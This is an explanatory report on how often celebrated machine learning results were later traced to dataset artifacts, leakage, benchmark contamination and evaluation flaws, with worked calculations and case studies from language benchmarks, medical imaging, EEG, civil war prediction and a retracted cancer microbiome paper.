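# How often celebrated machine learning results were later traced to artifacts and leakage

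## What counts as an artifact, and how does leakage inflate a score?

In machine learning, programs learn a skill from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers report progress mostly as scores, such as the share of photographs a program labels correctly, of exam questions it answers, or of tumours it finds. Some famous scores later turned out to have a more mundane explanation than the one first given, such as a quirk in the photographs, test answers that had reached the program beforehand, or a rival method that nobody had tuned. How often this has happened matters outside the field too, because companies and governments now use test scores to judge dangerous-capability claims. These are claims that an AI system can, or cannot, give serious help with severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or can act autonomously at a dangerous level.

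### Tests and the four ways they go wrong

A model is a program fitted to examples with known answers, such as 10,000 photographs of birds labeled by species. Researchers fit the model on one part of the data, the training set, and hold back the rest as the test set, which they use only to measure performance. Without this split, a program that merely stored every photograph with its label would score 100% but might fail on a new photograph. When data are scarce, researchers rotate the split. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into five parts, test on each part after training on the other four, and average the results.

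A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which many groups use to compare models. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how casually the practice developed, with machine learning researchers putting test sets on the internet even though statisticians advised locking them in a vault. A baseline is the simpler or older method that researchers compare a new one against. Baselines matter a great deal because, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes, the case for a new method rests largely on beating the previous best score. A headline result is therefore usually a difference between two scores, and an error in either can produce it.

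A *dataset artifact* is a pattern left by how people collected or labelled the data that lets a model score well without the intended ability. Suppose a team trains a model to tell two species of warbler apart by song, but one field worker recorded all the songs of the rarer species on a microphone with a faint hum. A model that detects the hum will score well on the test set, because the rarer species' recordings there have the hum too, but it will fail on recordings from a different microphone.

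*Leakage* means that a model receives information in training or evaluation that it would not have in real use, which inflates its score. For example, a bank might want to predict whether loan applicants will default. It trains a model on old files that include the number of reminder letters sent to each borrower. Only borrowers who have already missed a payment get letters, so this number gives the model information about defaults that the bank won't have when someone applies.

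*Contamination* is leakage in which a language model's training data included test questions or answers. For example, a chemistry teacher might post last year's exam online with solutions, a company might collect that page along with billions of others to train a chatbot, and a magazine might then test the chatbot on the same exam. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) searched a corpus used to train language models on tables for a test dataset on women's employment and found all 753 rows, answers included.

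An *evaluation flaw* is a fault in how systems are compared or scored. For example, a group might spend a month tuning its new translation system but run the old one on its default settings. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) documents a real case among tools that automatically search for a good model under a 60-second limit. One tool checked the clock only between candidate models and ran for as long as 1,351 seconds. Evaluation flaws can also lower a score. A marking script might expect "1/2" and reject "0.5", or testers might put too little effort into elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance during a test.

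These faults overlap. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and answer that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data, a definition that also covers the humming microphone. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, likewise acknowledge that some of what they call leakage could also be described as a model learning the wrong signal. The narrower terms are still useful because each fault requires a different check. Testing the model on recordings from another microphone reveals an artifact, whereas finding leakage requires tracing what information was available to the model and when.

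### Three groups of leakage

In May 2024, the running list that Kapoor and Narayanan keep at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers affected by leakage in scientific research that uses machine learning. They sort leakage into eight types in three groups.

Most of the textbook errors belong under *no clean separation of training and test data*. The crudest error is having no test set at all. More often, researchers preprocess the whole dataset before splitting it. They may copy rows of a rare class to balance the data, so that copies of the same row end up in both the training and test sets, or choose the most predictive input variables using every row, including the test rows. The original dataset may also contain duplicates.

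*Illegitimate features* are inputs the model should not have, often because they stand in for the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a model for predicting high blood pressure whose inputs included whether the patient took drugs to treat it. They don't divide this category into subtypes, because judging whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the field.

The remaining group is *test data not drawn from the population of interest*. Researchers may test a forecasting model on cases older than its training data, or test a model meant for new patients on new images of tissue from patients already in the training data. They may also leave out the hard cases, as in a study of autism that excluded borderline diagnoses. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier writers did not count such sampling bias as leakage, but include it because it has the same cause and effect.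 This wider definition increases the number of papers counted as affected.

### How much can a leak add? Two calculations

Take a test in which 10% of the items duplicate training items, and assume the model always gets those right. Its true accuracy, on items it has not met, is 70%. The score is then

0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 70% = 73%.

If a share *d* of the items are duplicates and true accuracy is *a*, the score rises by *d* × (1 − *a*). Weak models therefore gain more than strong ones. With 10% duplicates, a model with a true accuracy of 30% gains seven points, while a model at 95% gains half a point.

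CIFAR-100 is a popular benchmark of tiny photographs in 100 categories. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) found that about 10% of its test images had duplicates, nearly all of them in the training set. ResNet-110, a standard image model, had an error rate of 2.9% on the test images with duplicates in the training set and 26.05% on the whole test set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the overall error rate rose about three points, to 29.24%.

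The formula also helps explain why a large leak sometimes inflates a score only slightly. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) examined benchmarks in which a model has to name a malicious program's family from a grey-scale picture generated from the program. On one of them, Malimg, a third of the test pictures had a copy or near-copy in the training set, yet removing the duplicates lowered accuracy by less than one point. Published accuracy on Malimg is around 98%, so under the formula it could drop by only about one point. On five of the seven benchmarks where they retrained models, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points.

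The calculation's weak point is its assumption that a model is always right on test examples it saw in training. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) studied models that assign commodity codes to short purchase descriptions. Organisations often buy the same things repeatedly, so with a random split, about three in five test descriptions also appeared in the training set. On California's purchase orders, the best of the simple methods scored 56.0% on descriptions it had seen in training and 31.9% on new ones. It still got many repeated descriptions wrong because buyers had sometimes given the same text different codes. Leakage may not explain the whole 24-point gap, since things people buy often may be easier to classify anyway.

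The other calculation involves no duplicates at all. Suppose a team trains a model 20 times, every run is equally good, and true accuracy is 50%. The team tests each run on the same 200 items and publishes the best score. Chance alone moves each score, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the mean. With a standard error of about 3.5 points, the published score will look about 6.6 points too high, and a coin-flipping model will appear to get 56.6%. This inflation grows with the number of draws, quickly at first and then slowly. A University of Washington table of these expected maxima gives 0.56 standard errors for two draws and 1.54 for ten, or 2.0 and 5.4 points here.

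All this assumes that the runs' errors are independent. Real runs share the same 200 items, and if the items are easy, every score goes up together. *Winning by Peeking* points out that this shared part cancels out when one picks the maximum, so the plain standard error is too large. In an invented example, every run has a 90% chance of answering each item in one half of the test correctly, and a 10% chance for each item in the other half. Accuracy is still 50%, but the standard deviation between runs is now only about 2.1 points, and the bonus falls to about 4.0. If all 20 runs gave identical answers, there would be no bonus.

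Picking the best run on the test set counts as leakage even though no test item enters the training data. Sasse and colleagues explain that data researchers use to make a choice have in effect become training data. The practice also distorts comparisons. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports simulations in which two systems were equally good but one had more variants to choose from. Choosing and scoring on the same data added 1.5 points with three variants and 4.0 points with fifty, and the system with more variants won 71% to 88% of the time.

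### Which leaks matter most: Roth's experiment

Calculations like these give the effect of a leak under stated assumptions. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effect by deliberately adding leaks to clean analyses. Roth used 2,047 public tabular datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict; the median dataset had about 1,900 rows and 18 columns. For each dataset, Roth ran a correct five-fold cross-validation, then repeated it with one error added but the same folds and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). The difference between the two results is the effect of the error.

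The metric was AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model gives a random case where the true answer is yes a higher score than a random case where it is no. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A rise of 0.04 means that four more pairs in every hundred appear to be in the right order.

| Roth's class | The error | Rise in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Computing scaling factors and similar settings on the full data, test rows included | 0.005 at most |
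| Selection | Choosing a model, a seed or a stopping point by test performance | 0.008 to 0.045 |
| Memorization | Training on copies of test rows, or copying rows before the split | 0.001 to 0.073, depending on the model and the number of copies |
| Boundary | Splitting at random where real use has a divide, such as past and future | 0.023 on average, on 14 datasets with genuine dates |

The top row is surprising because machine learning courses warn students not to rescale their data before splitting it, yet doing so made almost no difference to the scores on these datasets. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by test score raised AUC by 0.040 on average, and the score rose on 92% of the datasets.

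Some of that 0.040 is probably real improvement, because Roth compared the chosen configuration with one picked at random, and the chosen one can be better as well as luckier. On datasets cut to 10,000 rows, picking the best of ten seeds added only 0.005, because luck averages out, while picking among configurations still added 0.039. Roth attributes what remains to true differences between the methods, and estimates that about 90% of the effect was luck at the typical size of 1,900 rows. That estimate depends on the assumption that seeds differ only by luck. The seed figures are also weak evidence because they vary between experiments. Picking the best of ten added 0.045 in one experiment. In another, it added 0.016 for random forests (a method that averages many decision trees) and nothing for logistic regression, whose result does not depend on the seed. The boundary figure is weaker still,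 because it comes from 14 datasets, the effect was positive in only 57% of them, and one dataset on credit card fraud accounts for a good part of the average.

The broad ordering has some independent support. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran 600 paired comparisons on eight small datasets and also found no effect from scaling. Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data raised AUC by 0.015. Replacing a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of all its rows, including test rows, raised AUC by 0.024. Roth found an increase of 0.021 for the same error.

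Both experiments used tabular data and fairly simple models. Roth did not test images or text and calls it an open question whether the results transfer to them, so the ordering can't yet be applied to leaks in large language models. Roth also left out illegitimate features that only an expert in the field would spot. These may well be the most damaging leaks, since a column that nearly reveals the answer can raise a score close to perfect.

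### From a flaw to a verdict

This report counts a result as celebrated if other researchers cite it heavily, if it appeared in a leading journal or conference, or if the press reported it widely. Results chosen this way are not typical of the field. Replication means testing an earlier claim again with independent data, and Kapoor and Narayanan point to evidence that findings that fail this test are cited more than findings that pass it.

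Once someone has shown a flaw, the claim is *overturned* if it fails without the flaw, has *shrunk* if it survives at a much smaller size, and has *held up* if it survives largely intact. The *detection lag* is the time from publication to the first public demonstration of the flaw. The verdict depends on the claim as much as on the flaw. Suppose the model that scored 73%, but would have scored 70% without duplicates, is compared with a simple rule that stores nothing and so gains nothing from duplicates. If the rule scores 72%, the claim that the model beats it is overturned. If the rule scores 69%, the model's lead has shrunk from four points to one. If the rule scores 40%, the lead only falls from 33 points to 30, so the claim has held up.

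A flaw in the evidence therefore leaves a claim unsupported but does not prove it false. The bank's model may predict defaults quite well without the column of reminder letters, but nobody will know until someone deletes the column and retrains the model. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point on their Princeton University page, where they say that a failure of this kind shows that the evidence falls short of the accepted standard, or that the claim holds in a narrower set of circumstances.

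Which of two models scores higher often stays the same even when both scores turn out to be inflated. All six image models that Barz and Denzler retested on CIFAR-100 lost accuracy, but their order did not change. Leakage can also hide a real difference between models. On one of Gupta's two collections of purchase records, the leaky split showed no difference between a modern neural network and a method that looks up the most similar past purchase. The network was ahead by 2.3 to 3.6 points on each of the three stricter splits.

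## Which celebrated results came from quirks in the dataset?

Many of the best-documented dataset artifacts come from language research, where teams often paid crowd workers to write the questions, and workers who are writing quickly fall into habits. The leading example is natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Researchers treated the task as a serious test of understanding. The two main benchmarks were SNLI, released in 2015 with about 570,000 sentence pairs, and a more varied successor called MultiNLI. By 2018 the best models scored about 89% on SNLI.

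### Answering without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Whether a hypothesis follows from or conflicts with a premise depends on the premise, so the classifier should have done about as well as always giving the most common answer, which scores 34.3% on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

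Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test at the same time with a different model and got 69.0% on SNLI. They tested ten datasets in all, and on six their model beat always guessing the most common answer. On one of those six, it also beat the best published result from models that were given both sentences.

The instructions to the crowd workers help explain these scores. For each premise, an SNLI worker had to write one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The quickest way to write a false one is to negate something, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. "Sleeping" did too, because it conflicts with almost any activity, and so did "cat", probably because many of the photographs behind the premises showed dogs. For true hypotheses, workers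 replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" or "outdoors". For uncertain ones, they added a detail or a motive, which made the sentences longer. The guidelines may have encouraged some of this, since their sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

Gururangan and colleagues tested how much this had helped the leading models by splitting the test questions into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three models they retrained scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, its score fell from 77.0% on all questions to 64.1% on the hard ones. The hard questions include those where the cue words point to the wrong answer, so 72.7% may understate what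 the model could do on questions with no cues. It is also about twice the score for guessing. The test therefore weakened the claim that these models could do inference, but did not overturn it.

Gururangan and colleagues released the hard questions as a separate test. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a replacement dataset of examples that people wrote to fool the strongest models of the time. In its second and third rounds, a model that read only the hypothesis scored about 42%, but a strong model that read both sentences scored about 43%, so the new test was at first too hard to distinguish the two models.

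Developers of large language models then mostly stopped using these benchmarks. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the major releases in *Lost in Inference* and found that only GPT-3's had included a score on any of them. The best models they tested reached 80% to 90% on some of the older benchmarks but no more than 70% on Adversarial NLI. They also read 40 of the largest model's "errors" on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity in every one, so by then the labels were partly limiting the score.

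### Rebalancing the questions

Another way to remove a cue is to add questions until the cue points to each answer equally often. The clearest case is the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a benchmark in which each question gives a claim, a reason and two possible linking assumptions, or warrants. The program must choose the only warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The two warrants are that other search engines don't redirect to Google and that all other search engines redirect to Google.

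In a 2018 contest on this task, all but one of the systems scored 60% or less, where guessing gives 50%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, then found that BERT, a language model from Google, reached 77%, three points below the average untrained person. They were suspicious, because the questions require knowledge about the world that nobody had supplied. (The 77% was also the best of 20 runs, and the median was 71%.)

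One cue was the word "not". In 64% of the questions it appeared in just one of the two warrants, and that warrant was the right one 61% of the time. BERT still reached 71% accuracy when Niven and Kao trained and tested it on the warrants alone, with no argument to complete. They then added a copy of every question with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct, so that any cue in the warrants favours neither answer. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%. These results overturned the claim that BERT came close to people at understanding arguments, and Niven and Kao proposed the balanced version as the new standard.

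*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), the paper that introduced the benchmark, had contained a hint of this two years earlier. In one experiment, adding the same kind of reversed questions to the training data left the models doing no better than guessing. The paper presented this as a sign that words and phrases alone could not solve the task, but the more likely explanation is that the reversed questions had cancelled out the cues.

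Visual question answering had a similar problem. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, released about 250,000 images with 760,000 questions, and expected that answering them would require a detailed understanding of the images. But Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, reported that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the image scored 87%. The workers who wrote the questions could see the images, and people rarely ask about objects that aren't there.

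A model that read only the question scored 48.2%, while the best model that also used the picture scored 60.4%. To build a second version of the dataset, Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 similar pictures for each question and asked them to pick one that changed the answer. Workers found none for 22% of the questions, so the new version is not fully balanced. The best model's score fell to 54.2% on the new version and recovered to 59.1% after training on the new data, which was about twice as large.

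The question-only model lost about as much, so those figures don't prove that the models ignored the pictures. The best model led it by 12.2 points on the old test, by 12.8 on the new one, and by 16.1 once both had trained on the new data. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in more than access to the picture. It suggests that the best model could use pictures all along, but that much of its headline score never depended on them.

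### What a partial-input test can and cannot show

These experiments all remove the information that the task is supposed to need and check whether the score stays high. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the steps. Researchers choose which part of each question to keep, cut the training and test examples down to that part, train a model from scratch on the shortened training examples, and test it on the shortened test set.

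A high partial-input score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model given the whole question takes it, because the test trains a different model that sees only part of the question. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models with the full input take the shortcut. They took 300 SNLI questions that a simple model or a hypothesis-only model had got right, and rewrote each premise so that the correct answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. One hypothesis describes a girl riding an ox in a desert. It contradicted the original premise, which put her in a green field, so the new premise put her on an ox in the Sahara.

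A model relying on cues in the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on ordinary SNLI, got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six possible changes of label. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but their table shows 42% when the answer changed from neutral to entailment. Averaged over all six changes, accuracy was about 73%, compared with 91% on the standard test. So RoBERTa used the premise most of the time, but the cues still misled it fairly often.

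A low score on a partial-input test doesn't prove that a dataset is free of artifacts. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, chosen so that only the pair revealed the answer. A model that saw both sentences could label every example correctly from the code words alone, but a model that saw only one sentence could not beat chance. They also found a milder, naturally occurring example in SNLI. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised a hypothesis-only model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although that noun looks useless to a person.

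### Questions on which the shortcut fails

Researchers can test whether a complete model relies on a suspected shortcut by writing questions that the shortcut gets wrong. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* for models trained on MultiNLI. They suspected that the models were answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reused words from the premise. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer for only half of them. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. Its results on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, were as follows:

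| Suspected shortcut | A pair where it fails | BERT, shortcut right | BERT, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| The hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

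Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, so the sentences are somewhat tricky, but the workers did equally well on both kinds of pair, while BERT's errors were almost all on one kind. The training data did little to prevent this, since MultiNLI contained 2,158 examples that fit the first shortcut and 261 that broke it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, an increase of about 8%, BERT's score on HANS rose to nearly 100%. Some of that gain probably came from familiarity with the templates. In a follow-up, they left certain sentence types out of the added examples, and BERT did well on some of those types but got every passive sentence wrong.

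HANS showed that BERT's 84% on MultiNLI did not mean it had learned the rules of inference. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a similar result for BERT, with 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the pairs where the first shortcut fails. But some models trained on the same data do much better. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) lists a later model, DeBERTa-v3, with 98.5% on HANS's word-overlap questions after training on MultiNLI. That figure comes from a table of best cases and may not be typical, but a quirk in the training data evidently doesn't determine what a model will learn from it.

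### X-rays and brain recordings

In medicine, models commonly use the source of the data as a shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on X-rays from two American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking Mount Sinai's X-rays above the others would therefore give an AUC of 0.86, and the researchers found that a network could identify the source of an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. Their pneumonia model had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University, a drop that testing only at the original two would have missed.

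In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined models whose positive and negative X-rays came largely from different collections. The models did very well on held-back images from those collections and much worse on images from other hospitals. They traced part of the difference to text markers at the edges of the images and to the patients' positioning. Such faults were common enough that a review of COVID-19 imaging papers the same year found no model fit for clinical use. No single dataset replaced these collections, and the usual remedy is to test on images from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

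Models trained on brain recordings can exploit when each recording was made. In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could tell which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at from EEG, a recording of electrical activity at the scalp. Its accuracy was about 83%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. But each volunteer had seen all the pictures of one kind in a single block. EEG signals drift, so recordings made around the same time tend to be similar, and a model could learn to recognise the block instead of the object. Li, Johansen and colleagues presented the pictures in random order and found accuracy close to chance, as reported in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2020).

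The original team disputed this in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). Both sides had taken recordings with the pictures in random order and labelled each recording by its position in time, as if it belonged to a block. These labels contain no information about the picture, so any success in predicting them must come from drift. The critics found that drift inflated accuracy by about 50%, and the original team found less than 10%. The original team also argued that showing pictures in rapid random order weakens the brain signals a model needs, in which case a score near chance does not prove that the signals were never there. The size of the inflation is still disputed, but the block design is flawed regardless, because a high score could reflect either the object in the picture or the time it was shown.

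### The network that learned the weather

The best-known story about a dataset artifact probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies all the held-out test photographs correctly but fails on new ones, because all the tank pictures in the dataset were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

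*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, collects versions of the story going back to the early 1990s and finds no original source for any of them. The versions contradict each other on almost every point. The tanks appear in sunshine in some and under cloud in others, and in one the cause is the way the film was developed. The story is set anywhere from the 1960s to the 1990s.

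Gwern's best guess is that the tank story began with a question from an audience. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested to the speaker that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No one is known to have confirmed this. Gwern suggests that the talk may have been about an Army-funded tank detection project from the same period. The published work on that project describes no such failure, and its preliminary work used image processing that removes overall brightness. A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, comes from an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a bad model to see whether people would notice.

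Gwern also argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger, because models usually keep much of their accuracy on data from elsewhere. That fits several of the cases above, where the result weakened but did not disappear. Complete failure like the one in the tank story is rarer, though it does occur.

### A fake-news corpus in 2026

One of the most widely used public datasets for detecting fake news combines 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published accuracies on it are often around 99%. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) ran a partial-input test that discarded the articles and kept only the subject label, such as "worldnews". The test gave a perfect score because the real and fake articles share no subject labels.

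Most studies use the text, so Verma looked there too. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones, and 19% of the test articles were exact copies of training articles. Removing the subject labels, the agency's name and the duplicates lowered the F1 score only from 0.994 to 0.981. This score combines how many fakes a model catches with how many of the articles it flags are fake. Deleting the 1,000 most predictive words as well lowered it to 0.926. The remaining signal was house style, which was spread across the whole text, and cleaning could not remove it. Splitting the training and test articles by date, which often exposes leakage, also made little difference because the publishers' styles hardly changed over the period.

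DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT that is more powerful than the simple word-counting models, reached an F1 of 0.999 on the ordinary test. On articles with different subject labels from those in training, its score fell further than theirs did, and it classified almost all of them as fake.

Verma then tried all the models on LIAR, a separate collection of political statements that fact-checkers had rated. The models had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as a rule that calls every statement true. LIAR's statements average 18 words, against about 415 for the news articles, so the change in length may explain part of the drop.

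## Which scientific and medical findings fell to leakage?

Crowd workers and hospitals created most dataset artifacts before modelling began. Many of the best-known failures in science and medicine started later, when researchers leaked the answers into their data through routine steps such as filling in missing values, correcting for differences between laboratories or choosing which variables to use.

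### Civil war prediction

Political scientists have long used logistic regression to estimate the risk of civil war. The method gives each variable, such as national income, a single weight and adds up the results. Four papers in leading journals reported that more complex models predicted wars better: Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019) and Kaufman and colleagues (2019). Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on civil war prediction with shared code and data, and found errors in only these four.

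The error in the 2016 paper arose during imputation, which means filling in missing values with estimates. It happened as follows:

1. The test set had 896 rows, and a civil war began in 19 of them. More than 95% of its values were missing, and 70 of the model's 90 variables had no values there at all.
2. The team filled the gaps with a program that estimates each missing value from the rest of the row and from similar rows. They ran it on the training and test rows together, and the information they gave it included the outcome, war or peace.
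3. When a peaceful test row had no figure for agricultural exports, the program therefore inserted one typical of peaceful rows in the training data. In the original data, the export figures for war and peace overlapped heavily. After imputation, the peaceful rows in both sets bunched together in the same narrow range.
4. The random forest learned that this range meant peace. Logistic regression gained less from the leak, because with one weight per variable it can only treat higher values as more dangerous or less dangerous. It can't single out a narrow band.

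Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with artificial data. They generated one variable and a yes-or-no outcome, deleted up to 95% of the variable's values, and filled the gaps in the same way. Deleting data should make prediction harder, but the measured accuracy rose as they deleted more.

They then redid the 2016 analysis, filling in the test set's missing values with a method fitted only to the training set. The random forest's AUC dropped from the published 0.94 to 0.64, slightly below that of the best logistic regression. The test set had only 19 wars, too few to tell from such a small difference which method is better.

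Colaresi and Mahmood had reused the filled-in dataset, and so had Wang. Wang's paper was one of two 2019 critiques of the 2016 paper. Neither critique identified the imputation error, which remained in the revised code that Muchlinski and colleagues released in reply.

Kaufman and colleagues predicted whether a war was under way, but some of their input variables revealed the answer, such as the rebels' aims, which the dataset recorded only if a war had begun. They also compared their models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. A rule that repeats last year's outcome is right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models beat it.

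| Paper | Measure | Complex model, published | Logistic regression, published | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | AUC | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

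These corrections overturn the claim that complex models are clearly better at this task. The other eight papers aren't necessarily reliable, because nine of the 12 reported no significance test or margin of error when comparing models. For example, Blair and Sambanis (2020), which had no leakage, reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUC.

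### A microbial signature for cancer

In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that different cancers carry distinctive mixtures of microbes. They searched 17,625 samples from 33 types of cancer for microbial DNA and trained models to recognise each type from that DNA. Most of the models were 95% to 100% accurate, and some worked from blood samples, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer.

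In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues reanalysed the data. They had become suspicious because many of the models relied on microbes never before found in people, including species from the ocean and extreme environments.

The reanalysis found two errors, the first of which was in the counting. Poore and colleagues had taken the DNA fragments that did not match the human genome and compared them with a database of microbes. The initial matching is imperfect, so millions of these fragments were still human. Many draft bacterial genomes in the database also contained stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial, so human fragments matched them and were counted as bacteria. The original analysis found an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus* DNA in bladder cancer samples, while the reanalysis found 36.

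The second error was leakage. Laboratories process samples differently, so Poore and colleagues normalised the counts to remove those differences. This step somehow introduced information about the type of cancer into the numbers. For example, none of the 79 samples of a rare adrenal cancer contained any DNA from a virus called *Hepandensovirus*, so every raw count was zero. Normalisation changed 71 of those zeros to exactly 3.078874655. Only 77 of the thousands of other samples ended up with a value that low or lower, so a model could find most of the adrenal cancers by looking for a low value for this virus.

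To measure the effect of the normalisation, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumour samples and 66 types of microbe for which every raw count was zero, so a model could learn nothing from the raw data. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original team's code. The median model detected 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Of the 32 models, 14 did at least as well as the published ones. Gihawi and colleagues could not identify the exact faulty step, but they suspected that the normalisation program had used information about the samples' groups.

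*Nature* retracted the paper in 2024. By then at least a dozen other studies had used its data, according to *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (2024). That analysis counted the microbes in 5,734 samples again and found that the original figures were often more than 1,000 times too high. In 2025 a journal retracted one of the studies that had used the data, on prognosis and drug response, according to *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* (2026).

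The original team still defends the broader idea. In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024), they cite support from an independent set of samples and from other laboratories. Such evidence could show that some tumours have characteristic microbes, and researchers had already linked particular bacteria to stomach and colon cancer. It would not validate the near-perfect accuracies, because the same code produced similar accuracies from samples with no microbial DNA to detect.

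### Suicidal thoughts in brain scans

In 2017, Just and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that a model could identify young people with suicidal thoughts from brain scans. Participants thought about words such as "death" while in the scanner. The model correctly classified 91% of 34 people, half of whom had suicidal thoughts. The team used leave-one-out cross-validation, training the model on everyone except one person, testing it on that person, and repeating this for each participant.

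The leak came from the choice of features. The final model used six of 30 words and five of about 25 brain regions. *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI* (Verstynen and Körding, 2021) concluded from the published methods that the team had picked the combination that gave the best accuracy on the same 34 people. The model classified each person without training on their data, but that data had already influenced which features it used.

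A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves for luck. The five regions were two from a list of about 11 and three from a list of about 14. Together with the choice of words, that allows about 12 billion combinations. If the scans contained no information, each combination would amount to 34 coin flips, and its chance of getting at least 31 people right (91%) would be about one in 2.6 million. On average, about 4,500 of the 12 billion combinations would still do so. The team's search tried only a tiny fraction of the combinations, but it added features one at a time and kept those that helped, which steered it toward combinations that happened to score well.

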